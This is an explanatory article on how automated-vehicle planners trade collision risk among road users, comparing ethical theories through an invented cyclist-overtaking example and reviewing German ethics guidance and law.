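# Specifying and evaluating moral-reasoning and risk-trade-off rules for automated vehicles

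## What an automated vehicle decides and where risk is traded

An automated vehicle has software that does all the driving, at least under stated conditions, such as inside a mapped city. The software continually chooses a speed, a position in the lane and a distance from everyone nearby. Each choice changes how likely a collision is and who would be harmed in it. A car that moves half a metre towards the centre line gives a cyclist more room and an oncoming driver less. People have to write the rule for that choice (specification) and judge whether the rule and the resulting driving are good enough (evaluation).

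Human drivers face the same choices and mostly make them individually, by instinct. A manufacturer has to make them in advance, and its decisions then apply wherever the software runs. The Bavarian research institute bidt draws this contrast in its account of machine ethics. The scale is already large, with the robotaxi company Waymo reporting more than 200 million driverless miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

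### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design, which splits driving into a sequence of stages. Sensing collects raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Perception turns the data into objects with positions and speeds, such as a cyclist 30 metres ahead moving at 15 km/h. Prediction forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. Planning produces a path and a speed for the car, and control converts these into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. The cycle then repeats with new data.

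The planning software, or planner, outputs a trajectory, which is a planned path together with the speed at each point along it. For example, "drift 80 centimetres to the left over two seconds while holding 40 km/h" describes a trajectory. The same path at 60 km/h is a different trajectory, and a collision at that speed would be worse for anyone the vehicle hit.

Most of the choices that affect people's safety are made in the planner, but some are made earlier. In *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) trace the chance of a collision to sensors with noise, limited range and blind areas, to perception that can misclassify or misplace an object, and to prediction that can get a person's intentions wrong. Someone has to decide how the car should behave under each of these uncertainties. For example, a van at the kerb may hide part of the pavement. If the planner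 assumes the hidden area is empty, the car keeps its speed and a child behind the van bears the risk. Allowing for an unseen person means the car slows down and its passengers lose a few seconds.

*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes a car deciding whether to change lanes. Its software is 90% confident that there is a pedestrian ahead on the pavement, estimates a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and is 98% certain that the car's blind spot is clear. Multiplying the first two figures gives a 63% chance of a person in the road, against a 2% chance of a vehicle alongside, so the decision looks easy. It gets harder as the chance of a person in the road falls. An engineer who sets the confidence level at which the car reacts has already traded missed pedestrians against false alarms, which expose the driver behind to sudden braking.

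Control also affects risk. A vehicle may plan to leave a cyclist a one-metre gap, but steering error can make the actual gap smaller, so the planned gap has to include a margin for error.

Many newer systems replace some or all of these stages with a learned policy, which is driving behaviour produced by training on data or feedback rather than written out as rules. A network that trains on recordings of drivers who leave cyclists about a metre will tend to leave about a metre, even though no one specified that distance. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Tesla's 2024 driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network running from camera images to the controls. This is usually called end-to-end driving, but the term covers a range of designs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as end-to-end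 when training optimises the whole mapping for the final driving action, even if its intermediate stages still contain recognisable objects and maps.

Rule writers can intervene at different points in staged and fully learned systems. In a staged system, they can usually change a setting or a line of code, and, as *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) points out, a failure is easier to trace to one component. In a fully learned system, a rule has to act through the training examples, the rewards, or a check on the output. Waymo uses an output check alongside training. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that generates trajectories and a separate onboard layer that verifies them, and the company's 2026 post adds that the layer tests each trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws. These are Waymo's own descriptions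 of its design, and neither post reports how often the layer rejects a trajectory.

### Harm, risk and the planner's score

Harm is how badly a collision would hurt a given person. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, put it on a scale from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). Nudging a cyclist at walking pace would score near 0, and hitting her at 80 km/h would score near 1. They estimate harm from the speeds and masses of the two parties, the angle of the collision and the area of impact, with coefficients fitted to US crash records. They fit separate models for people inside vehicles and for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, who have no vehicle body to protect them. They deliberately leave out age and gender.

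Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to a given person. If a manoeuvre has a one in a thousand chance of hitting a cyclist, and the collision would do her harm of 0.5, her risk is 0.0005. Risk is calculated for each person because the driver in the same collision may be unhurt. Multiplying probability by harm can give frequent minor injuries and rare deaths the same risk. A 10% chance of a bruise (harm 0.01) and a 0.1% chance of death (harm 1) both give a risk of 0.001, though few people would consider them equivalent.

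A planner can hardly avoid dividing risk between people. In an example from the 2021 paper by Geisslinger and colleagues, a car drives between a cyclist and a truck, and the closer it moves to the truck, the more of the danger shifts from the cyclist to the car's occupants. A manoeuvre's risk distribution is how its total risk divides among the people it affects. A 2014 Google patent describes a similar case, in which a car between a large truck and a small car shifts towards the small car. Geisslinger and colleagues interpret this as a way for the car to reduce its own exposure. Goodall interprets it as a way to maximise overall safety, but objects that it still moves risk onto drivers of small cars without anyone's consent. The same code can serve either purpose, so there is good reason to ask a developer for the purpose as well as the code.

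Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, measured how far a planner can shift risk between the car and other road users. In 683 simulated scenarios, they compared a planner that minimised only the car's own risk with one that also counted the risk to every other road user. The second planner raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the others' by 8.4% to 22.3%. These percentages may not carry over to real streets, because the other vehicles in the simulations did not react to the car and the researchers set by hand how uncertain the others were about its movements. It seems much safer to conclude that changing the planner's objective changes how risk is distributed.

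A planner usually compares trajectories with a cost function, a formula that scores each candidate, and picks the one with the lowest score. Goodall reproduces an example from another Google patent, in which a car has stopped behind a truck that hides the traffic light and could move into the left lane to see better. The patent lists bad events, gives each a magnitude, and multiplies that by the event's probability to get a penalty. A crash with an oncoming vehicle has magnitude 20,000 and probability 0.01%, for a penalty of 2. Hitting a pedestrian has magnitude 100,000 and probability 0.001%, for a penalty of 1. Losing the view from one camera has magnitude 10 and probability 10%, also for a penalty of 1. Goodall stresses that the magnitudes are only examples, but they illustrate how a cost function puts every event on one scale, so that a large enough chance of a small nuisance can outweigh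 a small chance of a death.

A hard limit, by contrast, is a condition that a trajectory must meet whatever its score, such as "never exceed the posted speed". As is usual, the planner in *RACP* (2024) generates many trajectories, discards those that break a constraint, then chooses the one with the best score from the rest. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp add a ceiling on risk. In their illustration, overtaking cyclists exceeds the ceiling, so the car stays behind them however much time overtaking would save. The car may exceed the ceiling only when no trajectory meets it, because the car has to do something.

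### Ordinary driving, near-crashes and dilemma cases

In ordinary driving, no collision is imminent, and an automated vehicle chooses its lane position, its following distance, and how much room to leave a pedestrian. Every option will almost certainly end safely. Goodall argues on statistical grounds that these are still ethical choices, because once software sets them, any imbalance in crash risk leads to a matching imbalance in actual crashes, even though no single passenger would notice it.

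In a near-crash situation, such as when another car cuts in or the car in front brakes hard, a collision will follow unless someone acts quickly. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, call such cases ethically straightforward because everyone gains if the car avoids the crash. That is mostly right, though hard braking can still shift some risk to the driver behind.

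A dilemma case is a situation in which every available action is expected to harm someone. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) explains why even flawless software could not avoid every crash. For example, a car waiting at a red light with traffic on every side cannot escape a distracted truck driver approaching from behind. In the paper's example of a moral choice, an oncoming bus swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a crash if the bus corrects its course but otherwise causes a severe one.

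People usually discuss dilemma cases through the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed. In a common version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a switch to divert it to another track, where it will kill one person. Philosophers vary the details to find out what affects people's answers, such as whether the bystander has to push someone instead of pulling a switch.

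Writers adapted the trolley problem to the road by replacing the trolley with a car and the bystander with the car's software. In one version, a child runs out in front of a tunnel, and the car must either hit the child or strike the tunnel entrance and kill its occupant. A human driver has no time to deliberate in that second, and few people would judge a reflex as they judge a considered decision. Software has time to compare options, and it does so using logic that a programmer wrote months or years earlier, as Goodall noted in a 2014 paper. The adaptation caught on because a company might really have to make the deliberate choice that is artificial for a human driver.

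The trolley problem fits driving poorly in other respects too. Geisslinger and colleagues object that it makes deaths certain, offers two options where a car has a continuous range, and often omits how the danger arose and who caused it. It is still useful for testing how a rule handles extreme cases. In Goodall's example, a car that always maximises safety must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. It would hit the rider with the helmet every time, which many people would find unfair.

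Using one rule for every situation also has a practical advantage over writing a separate ethics module for dilemma cases, because the software does not have to recognise a dilemma. In a study of ordinary drivers by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, researchers often could not use sensor data to tell a near-crash from a "flying pass", in which a driver approaches a stopped queue at speed and swings into an empty turning lane. They had to check video of the drivers' faces for alarm.

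### An illustrative case: passing a cyclist

Overtaking a cyclist is a routine manoeuvre that can have serious consequences. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) cites US government figures of 1,166 cyclist deaths and about 49,989 injuries in 2023, and attributes a disproportionate share of the severe harm to overtaking. Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists about such a case, in which an automated car taking a commuter to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing, and the opposite lane is empty. The specialists consistently put safety first and were flexible about the rule against crossing the line. The researchers recruited them through their own networks and referrals, so the interviews are better evidence of which reasons matter than of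 how many people hold them.

The example below and its numbers are invented. It adds an oncoming car. The automated car can pass the cyclist close, at a middle distance or wide, or it can wait behind. A collision with the cyclist has severity 0.5 for the cyclist. A collision with the oncoming car has severity 0.3 each for the passenger and the oncoming driver. Waiting adds two rear-end collisions, each with severity 0.3 for the passenger. Collisions are counted per million manoeuvres, and each risk is the number of collisions multiplied by their severity.

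| Manoeuvre | Collisions with cyclist | Collisions with oncoming car | Rear-end collisions | Risk to cyclist | Risk to passenger | Risk to oncoming driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 24 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Middle pass | 10 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Wide pass | 2 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Wait behind | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The middle and wide passes cross a solid centre line. Waiting delays the vehicle by 20 seconds. The example leaves out the driver following behind, who would also be in any rear-end collision.

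No pass makes anyone in the table safer than waiting does, so if only risk counted, the car would wait. Risk has to be traded once the 20-second delay matters or the road gives the car no good place to stay behind the cyclist. The three passes then have to be compared. The close pass has the lowest total risk (13.2, against 17 and 19) but puts nearly all of it on the cyclist, so a rule that minimizes total risk would choose it, while a rule that protects the most exposed person would not. Over ten million passes, the close option would produce 240 collisions with cyclists and the wide option 20.

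### What specification and evaluation involve

Whoever writes a rule for this road must answer questions that the table leaves open. They must decide whose risk counts, including whether the following driver's does, and what the harm scale may take into account. They must also decide how to weigh one person's risk against another's, how much danger is acceptable to avoid a given delay, and whether the solid line is a hard limit or may be crossed for a good enough reason. They then have to put the answers in a form that the software can use, such as a weight, a constraint or a training signal, and specify what the car does when no trajectory satisfies them all.

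Evaluation starts with the inputs, which are hard to check. At two collisions per million wide passes, a car would on average make 500,000 such passes before it hit one cyclist, so a few thousand trouble-free passes on a test route provide almost no evidence about that figure. Simulation can supply enough passes, but the type of test matters. An open-loop test only compares the software's output with a recording, in which the cyclist rides on regardless of what the car does. Guan and colleagues conclude that measuring the distance from a recorded path gives limited evidence of safe driving. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what happens next, so an evaluator can see whether a close pass makes the cyclist swerve, provided the simulated cyclist behaves like a real one.

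The evaluator also needs a standard of comparison, often a reference driver, meaning a real or modelled human driver. Once the vehicle is in service, the evaluator needs crash and near-crash records as well. Two kinds of failure need separate tests. A car may fail to follow a sound rule, which calls for an engineering repair, or it may follow a bad rule exactly, in which case it will pass a compliance test.

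## What the main ethical theories tell the vehicle to do

An ethical theory can guide a planner only after someone has turned it into a rule, with inputs the car can estimate and an output that ranks one trajectory above another. Utilitarianism is easy to convert because it already involves a sum, but virtue ethics can hardly be converted at all. The cyclist example, with its close, middle and wide passes, allows the theories to be compared and shows why a rule about risk must also give some value to reaching the destination.

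### Totals, the worst-off person and equality

Utilitarians judge an action by its consequences and give everyone's welfare the same weight. A utilitarian planner adds up the risk to everyone and takes the trajectory with the lowest total. It needs a collision probability and a harm estimate for each person, but it can ignore who they are and who caused the danger. Of the three passes, it picks the close one, which puts nearly all the risk on the cyclist. A utilitarian can accept this because gains to other people can outweigh her loss. A utilitarian could object that close passes frighten people off cycling, but someone would have to estimate that effect and add it to the total.

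The worst-off principle gives priority to the person facing the greatest risk. It uses the same inputs but compares only the highest individual figure for each pass. That figure is 12 for the close pass, 6 for the middle and 9 for the wide, so the car takes the middle pass.

The maximin rule can give different answers depending on whether it is applied to risk or to harm. Geisslinger and colleagues define their Maximin principle by the greatest possible harm, however unlikely. This version can't decide the cyclist example, because a collision of severity 0.5 is possible whatever the car does. They also give a counterexample in which one option exposes a single person to a 1% chance of harm 1 and leaves everyone else safe, while the other makes harm of 0.99 certain for that person and any number of others. The harm version selects the second option. The risk version selects the first, because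 the highest individual risk is 0.01 in the first option and 0.99 in the second. But the risk version still takes only the highest individual risk into account. It would lower one person's risk from 6 to 5.9 even if that raised the risk to each of a thousand others from 0 to 5.8.

An equality rule minimises the differences between people's risks. The gaps between each pair of people add up to 22.8 for the close pass, 2 for the middle pass and 16 for the wide pass, so this rule also selects the middle pass. Waiting behind the cyclist scores 2 as well, so the rule ranks it no better than the middle pass, even though waiting is safer for all three people. Geisslinger and colleagues give an extreme example of the same defect, in which the rule rates two certain deaths as better than a 1% chance that one of the two people suffers a trivial injury.

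The table gives each rule's score, and lower is better. The last two rows count one person's risk alone.

| What the rule minimises | Close pass | Middle pass | Wide pass | Wait behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 13.2 | 17 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Highest individual risk | 12 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Differences between people | 22.8 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| Cyclist's risk | 12 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Passenger's risk | 0.6 | 6 | 9 | 0.6 |

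Geisslinger and colleagues conclude that no single principle is adequate and combine the first three with weights, which a later section takes up.

### Duties, agreements and character

Duty-based ethics, or deontology, judges an action by whether it conforms to a moral rule, so a good result cannot by itself justify breaking one. Immanuel Kant's test, to act only on a principle that you could will to be a universal law, is too general to program, so researchers have proposed narrower lists of rules. Some lists classify actions as forbidden, permitted or obligatory. Others rank duties, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, where protecting people from injury comes before obeying them. A duty-based rule takes as input the duties that each action would break and returns the set of permitted actions, which may contain several trajectories or none.

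In the cyclist example, the result depends on which duties the car is given. "Do not cross a solid line" rules out the middle and wide passes, leaving waiting and the close pass, which is the most dangerous for the cyclist. "Leave a cyclist plenty of room" rules out the close pass, so a car with both duties can only wait. Neither duty involves probability, and Geisslinger and colleagues object that a car might drive dangerously to obey a strict rule.

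A duty can give a definite answer in an emergency. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that a car should not swerve to avoid a person or vehicle in its path unless it can do so without imposing risks on others. He bases this on how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed, and thinks it holds even for someone who would divert the trolley to save five people. Taken literally, though, the rule forbids nearly every swerve, because almost any swerve slightly increases the risk to someone else. A programmer would therefore have to set a threshold below which the added risk is ignored.

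Contractualists ask which principles people could agree to. In John Rawls's version, people choose without knowing which position they will occupy. Derek Leben used this idea in 2017 to design a crash algorithm that estimates each person's chance of survival. He argued that self-interested people behind this "veil of ignorance" would want the lowest payoff to be as high as possible. Applied to risk, that again gives the middle pass. However, someone behind the same veil with an equal chance of being the cyclist, the passenger or the oncoming driver might sensibly choose the close pass, because its average risk is 4.4, compared with 5.7 for the middle pass and 6.3 for the wide one. The choice depends on how cautious the people behind the veil are, which Rawls's set-up has to assume.

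In T. M. Scanlon's version, we look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject and weigh objections one person at a time. The cyclist can object that the close pass exposes her to twelve times the risk of the wide one, and the passenger can object that the wide pass raises his risk from 0.6 to 9. Someone then has to judge which objection is reasonable, and may consider consent, responsibility and who benefits from the trip. The theory doesn't give the planner a quantity to calculate, though designers could make the judgement in advance and program the result.

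Virtue ethics starts from good character, including prudence, courage, temperance and justice. A considerate driver probably would not squeeze past a cyclist, but the theory has no procedure for comparing a risk of 12 to one person with a risk of 9 to two others. Researchers who want to apply it to cars mostly use machine learning, rewarding examples of good conduct. Geisslinger and colleagues think the approach could allow for a vehicle's role, so that an ambulance might drive differently from a private car. They reject it for now because nobody could explain how a trained car had acquired its traits or say who is responsible for its actions. They also cite the objection that a car trained by watching people would learn common behavior, which may not be right.

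### Why the car needs a value for mobility

If only risk counted, the car would wait behind the cyclist indefinitely and, strictly speaking, would never drive at all. Anyone who wants the car to get somewhere must also give time or mobility some value, and the theories differ on how that value should count.

A utilitarian counts the passengers' delay along with the expected harm. A million waits of 20 seconds add up to about 231 days. Replacing those waits with close passes adds 11.6 units of expected harm, where one unit is the greatest possible harm to one person. The close pass is therefore better only if about 20 days of waiting, spread over many passengers, are as bad as one death. Few people would accept that trade, so on these numbers the utilitarian car waits too. The example's collision rates are probably far too high. If they were all a hundred times lower, the trade would be about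 2,000 days of waiting per death, and the answer would be less obvious. Counting the delay to drivers stuck behind the car also strengthens the case for passing, so a developer has to decide whose time counts.

Scanlon's contractualism does not allow small losses to be added up across people in this way. No single passenger loses more than 20 seconds, and a 20-second delay is a weak objection compared with a cyclist's injury, however many passengers are delayed. A contractualist can still allow overtaking by comparing what each person stands to gain and lose beforehand. The cyclist also depends on roads that move goods and ambulances, and she might accept a very small risk in return. The theory sets no threshold for that risk, so how small it must be is a matter of judgement.

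### Ethical Valence Theory

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) combines parts of these theories in a procedure for dilemma cases. In its Ethical Valence Theory, every road user has a claim on the vehicle not to be harmed, and the worse the injury would be, the stronger the claim. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public finds it to satisfy that person's claim. A "moral profile" then determines how the car weighs its passengers' claims against everyone else's.

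The car first checks whether any available action satisfies three duties: keep passengers' lives out of danger, do the same for other road users, and obey traffic regulations. If one does, ordinary planning continues. If none does, the car follows its profile. Evans and colleagues describe two profiles. "Risk-averse altruism" protects the person with the highest valence unless the danger to the passengers is severe. "Threshold egoism" protects the passengers unless the danger to someone with a higher valence is severe. Severity depends on the abrupt change in a person's speed during a collision, with limits of 7.78 metres per second for a frontal vehicle crash and 6.94 for a pedestrian.

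In their example, the car can hit an oncoming vehicle, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence and the car's own occupants the lowest. Changing only the car's initial speed reverses both profiles' choices.

| Initial speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 27 km/h | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

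At 54 km/h the wall would severely endanger the passengers, so the altruistic profile switches to protecting them and the car hits the child. The egoistic profile switches to protecting the child, because the danger to the child is severe too. A developer who chose a profile by its name could therefore get the opposite of what they wanted at higher speeds. The switch is also abrupt, so a small error in estimating speed could change who gets hit. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that this all-or-nothing change may look extreme and that many compromises are possible.

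The theory takes its focus on individual claims from Scanlon, and Evans and colleagues say that it prevents the car from adding claims together. Their ranking of groups fits awkwardly with this because it favors the vehicle with more high-ranking occupants. The valences are even more controversial, since the example ranks people by type of road user and also by age, which some official guidance forbids. Evans and colleagues present the example as a "what if" study and suggest that ranking people only by their vulnerability on the road might meet stricter requirements.

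Waiting behind the cyclist breaks none of the three duties, so the theory does not guide the passing decision. Suppose someone extended it to ordinary driving, gave the cyclist the highest valence and treated any risk above 10 as severe. Among the three passes, risk-averse altruism would select the wide one and threshold egoism the middle one. If the limit for severe risk were 7, both would select the middle pass, so whoever sets the limit may have more influence than whoever picks the profile.

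### Whether the car may favour its passengers

Evans and colleagues offer a moral argument for some partiality toward passengers. A passenger may see the car as acting on her behalf, as she would act for herself and her family if she were driving, and she can reasonably expect it to give their safety some extra weight. Evans and colleagues do not think that only her interests should count. There is also a commercial argument, because surveys suggest that many people want to buy a car that protects them first. Geisslinger and colleagues cite a 2016 report that Mercedes-Benz intended its self-driving cars to put occupants' safety ahead of pedestrians' safety.

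In the cyclist example, a rule that gives the passenger complete priority counts only the passenger's risk, which is 0.6 whether the car passes close or waits. If the rule then breaks ties by journey time, the car passes close, raising the cyclist's risk from 1 to 12 so that the passenger can arrive 20 seconds earlier.

In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Brian Berkey argues against passenger priority in traffic that mixes automated and human-driven vehicles. He describes a bus carrying a driver and 30 passengers that has swerved into an automated car's lane on a cliff road. If the car keeps going, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of going over the cliff. If the car steers into the cliff wall, its one occupant has a 10% risk of death and the bus has a 99% chance of continuing safely. A car that always put its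 occupant first would keep going, even though the expected number of deaths would be about 28, compared with at most about 0.4 if it steered into the wall.

In another of Berkey's cases, an automated SUV comes upon a small car stopped across its lane. The SUV can cross the road to the far shoulder, where its occupant will probably be unhurt. If it does, an oncoming truck is likely to swerve into the stopped car, with a roughly 63% chance that both people in the car die. The SUV may never touch another vehicle, so counting only its own collisions could make the maneuver look like a success.

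Berkey instead proposes distributing the risks of the road as equally as possible unless there is a morally compelling reason not to. Reducing total harm usually counts as such a reason. He thinks equalising risk and reducing total harm seldom conflict, because people do not know in advance which position they will occupy in a crash. This is plausible for two drivers who could easily have been in each other's place, but much less so for someone who cycles to work every day and never drives, because a rule that favours passing cyclists closely would put the risk on her each time.

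Berkey argues separately that people who choose to ride in a car should bear a larger share of the risk than pedestrians and cyclists, who bring little or no danger to the road, because the riders bring a serious danger and enjoy the benefit. This supports the middle or wide pass, though he does not defend the point in detail or say how much larger the share should be. The argument from choice is also weaker for a child in the back seat, or for a disabled passenger who has no other way to travel.

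Much of his case against giving passengers priority over other car users depends on differences in wealth. If automated cars are expensive at first, passenger priority would shift danger from richer people to those who cannot afford one. He accepts that if everyone had equal access, people who chose the safer vehicle could claim some priority over those who kept driving. He also concedes that cheap automated rides would reduce the inequality if they spread quickly. Robotaxis therefore weaken his argument about car users, but not his argument about pedestrians and cyclists.

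One objection is that carmakers already sell large SUVs, which protect their occupants at other people's expense. Berkey answers that this is troubling too, and that people overlook it because making most products safer for the buyer harms nobody else. A harder objection is that passenger-first cars might still make everyone safer than they are today, and that buyers might refuse anything else. If the only choice were between passenger-first cars and today's driving, Berkey would accept the passenger-first cars. He doubts that it is, since firms could explain to buyers that an impartial automated car is still much safer than driving themselves, but he offers no evidence that this would persuade them.

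Berkey concludes that no firm may be the first to sell a car that systematically favours its occupants. Once one firm has done so, the others are probably free to follow, because holding back would no longer change how risk is distributed. An obligation that disappears after one breach gives weak protection, and Berkey expects few firms to respect it. He would prefer a legal requirement, which would bind every firm at once.

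### The dispute over trolley cases

Berkey's examples closely resemble the trolley problem, and philosophers disagree about whether such cases help. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, describes the comparison between vehicle accidents and the trolley problem as controversial. As noted earlier, critics mainly object that trolley cases treat outcomes as certain, allow only two choices and leave out responsibility.

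Some also doubt that a car could ever face a trolley case. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), argues that the assumptions behind these cases are in tension, because a car moving too fast to avoid a collision is unlikely to have enough control to choose whom it hits. Davnall, in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues from vehicle dynamics that the car should simply perform its best emergency stop. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that this fails when the obstacles are at different distances, since straight-line braking may then hit the nearer one. Robinson, Smyth and colleagues, in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions* (2021), observe that always braking is itself a policy, which someone has to defend if the car brakes into a child when it could have steered into a wall.

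Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies that trolley cases would be useful even if they never happened. The ideal gas law helps explain how real gases behave, although no real gas is ideal. Similarly, a simplified case can isolate one feature of an action and show whether it matters morally. Most people think that a trolley driver may divert the trolley and kill one person to save five, but that a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five. The numbers are the same, so something besides the amount of harm must matter. Philippa Foot's explanation was that the driver chooses between killing one and killing five, while the surgeon chooses between killing one and letting five die.

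Keeling also describes a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car could save the crowd by accelerating into him, and a rule that minimised harm would require it to do so. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake instead, and many readers will agree. This is a good argument against a rule that counts only harm. But Keeling directs it at researchers who had called avoiding harm the "main safety goal" for a driver, and the example does not refute that more modest claim.

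The objection about certainty is harder to answer. Keeling's reply uses the standard model of decisions under risk, in which a car should choose the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_i cr(\omega_i)\,u(x_i)$$

Here $cr(\omega_i)$ is the probability the car assigns to state $\omega_i$, such as "the pedestrian steps out", and $u(x_i)$ is the moral value of the action's outcome in that state. On this view, trolley cases are still relevant under uncertainty because they help to settle what $u$ should measure, while $cr$ accounts for the uncertainty.

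That works for some questions, such as whether killing is worse than letting die, but it does not help much with how to distribute risk. In the cyclist example, a collision with the cyclist is equally severe on all three passes, and only the probabilities differ. A developer cannot use a case with certain outcomes to decide whether a risk of 12 to one person is worse than a risk of 6 to each of two people and 5 to a third. Geisslinger and colleagues applied their three rules to the classic trolley case and found that only the total-risk rule gave an answer, while the options tied under the worst-off and equality rules. When they changed the five deaths to five injuries of severity 0.2, the totals tied and the other two rules favoured hitting the five. Developers therefore cannot use the standard case to choose between these rules, though a redesigned case can separate them. Berkey's solution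 is to write the probabilities into the case, which seems right.

The complaint about having only two choices also has merit. If the cyclist example had offered only the close and wide passes, the vehicle would have seemed to have to endanger either the cyclist or the people in the cars. That version would have left out waiting, which is at least as safe for all of them. An analyst who borrows the format needs to check that the dilemma doesn't exist only because options were left out.

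On responsibility, Keeling argues that a missing factor does not make the others irrelevant. That is true, but a planner that has to rank actions still needs the missing factor. Geisslinger and colleagues think it reasonable for a pedestrian who crosses against a red light to bear more of the risk, yet they leave responsibility out of their formula because they cannot measure it. Robinson and colleagues raise a similar difficulty with protecting people who are not "involved", since it is unclear whether a pedestrian on the pavement is involved from the start or only once the car's planner selects a swerve.

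In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) criticizes only the use of dilemmas as benchmarks. Some researchers score an algorithm by how closely its choices match the majority's answers to trolley cases. LaCroix calls this a category mistake because a dilemma has no right answer by design, so the score measures agreement with survey respondents. He allows that dilemmas could serve as tests if people had already settled on the correct ethical theory. Developers can still use dilemmas to test whether software follows a given principle, without settling whether the principle is correct. For example, if a company says that its planner follows the worst-off principle, an engineer can build a dilemma in which that principle has a clear answer and check whether the software gives it.

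## What laws and official guidance already require

The law may forbid the trajectory that a designer's chosen ethical theory recommends. In the cyclist example, German law would probably exclude all three passes. The middle and wide passes cross a solid line, and the close pass is unlikely to leave the cyclist the minimum gap that the general traffic code requires, which is 1.5 metres in town and 2 metres outside it. An automated car has to follow the traffic rules that apply to drivers, so it waits behind the cyclist, whether it is designed to minimise total risk or to protect the worst-off person. The choice between those aims matters again on a road with a dashed line, because the code sets a minimum gap but doesn't specify how much further out the car should go.

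### The German ethics commission's rules

Germany's transport minister set up a commission of 14 experts in 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop, the head of a consumer federation and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The report of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) contains 20 rules. The rules are advisory, although Traffic Technology Today reported that the German cabinet adopted an action plan to implement them.

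Rule 9, the best known, prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. Asked in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* whether a car should hit a child or an older person, commission member Christoph Lütge replied that human dignity is inviolable, so the car should not decide by such characteristics.

The same rule forbids offsetting victims against one another but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". These statements are hard to combine, because a planner that minimises expected injuries will sometimes endanger one person to spare several. One way to reconcile them is to distinguish a policy chosen in advance, which can lower everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be in which position, from a choice made during a crash, which sacrifices a particular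 person. This distinction is hard to apply to a car, which runs the same code in both cases.

Rule 8 states that nobody can program a car's response to a genuine dilemma, such as a choice between one life and another, in a way that is ethically beyond question. The commission points out that a human driver who killed one person to save several would be acting unlawfully, but not necessarily culpably. A court makes that judgement afterwards, knowing the circumstances, and a programmer can't turn it into a general instruction beforehand. This is a good reason for modesty about dilemma cases, but it does not specify what the car should do in one.

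Two other rules affect ordinary driving more. Rule 5 says that driving should be defensive and anticipatory, and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. Read literally, it allows only the wide pass or waiting in the cyclist example, since both give the cyclist a risk of 1. Rule 2 allows automated vehicles to be licensed only if they cause less harm than human drivers, which the commission calls a positive balance of risks.

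### What German law forbids

Some of this guidance became law in 2021, when Germany added rules on driverless vehicles to its Road Traffic Act. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the government bill, required each vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- It is designed to avoid and reduce harm.
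- If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, it takes account of their importance and gives human life the highest priority.
- If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, it does not weight them by personal features.

A May 2026 briefing by parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), describes the same requirements as current law.

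The third condition rules out the ranking by age in Evans and colleagues' worked example. The clause does not list personal features, so it is less clear what else counts as one. Goodall's two motorcyclists differ only in that one wears a helmet, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that is a personal feature. The number of people in danger is not a personal feature of any of them, so the clause does not settle whether a car may endanger one person to save five.

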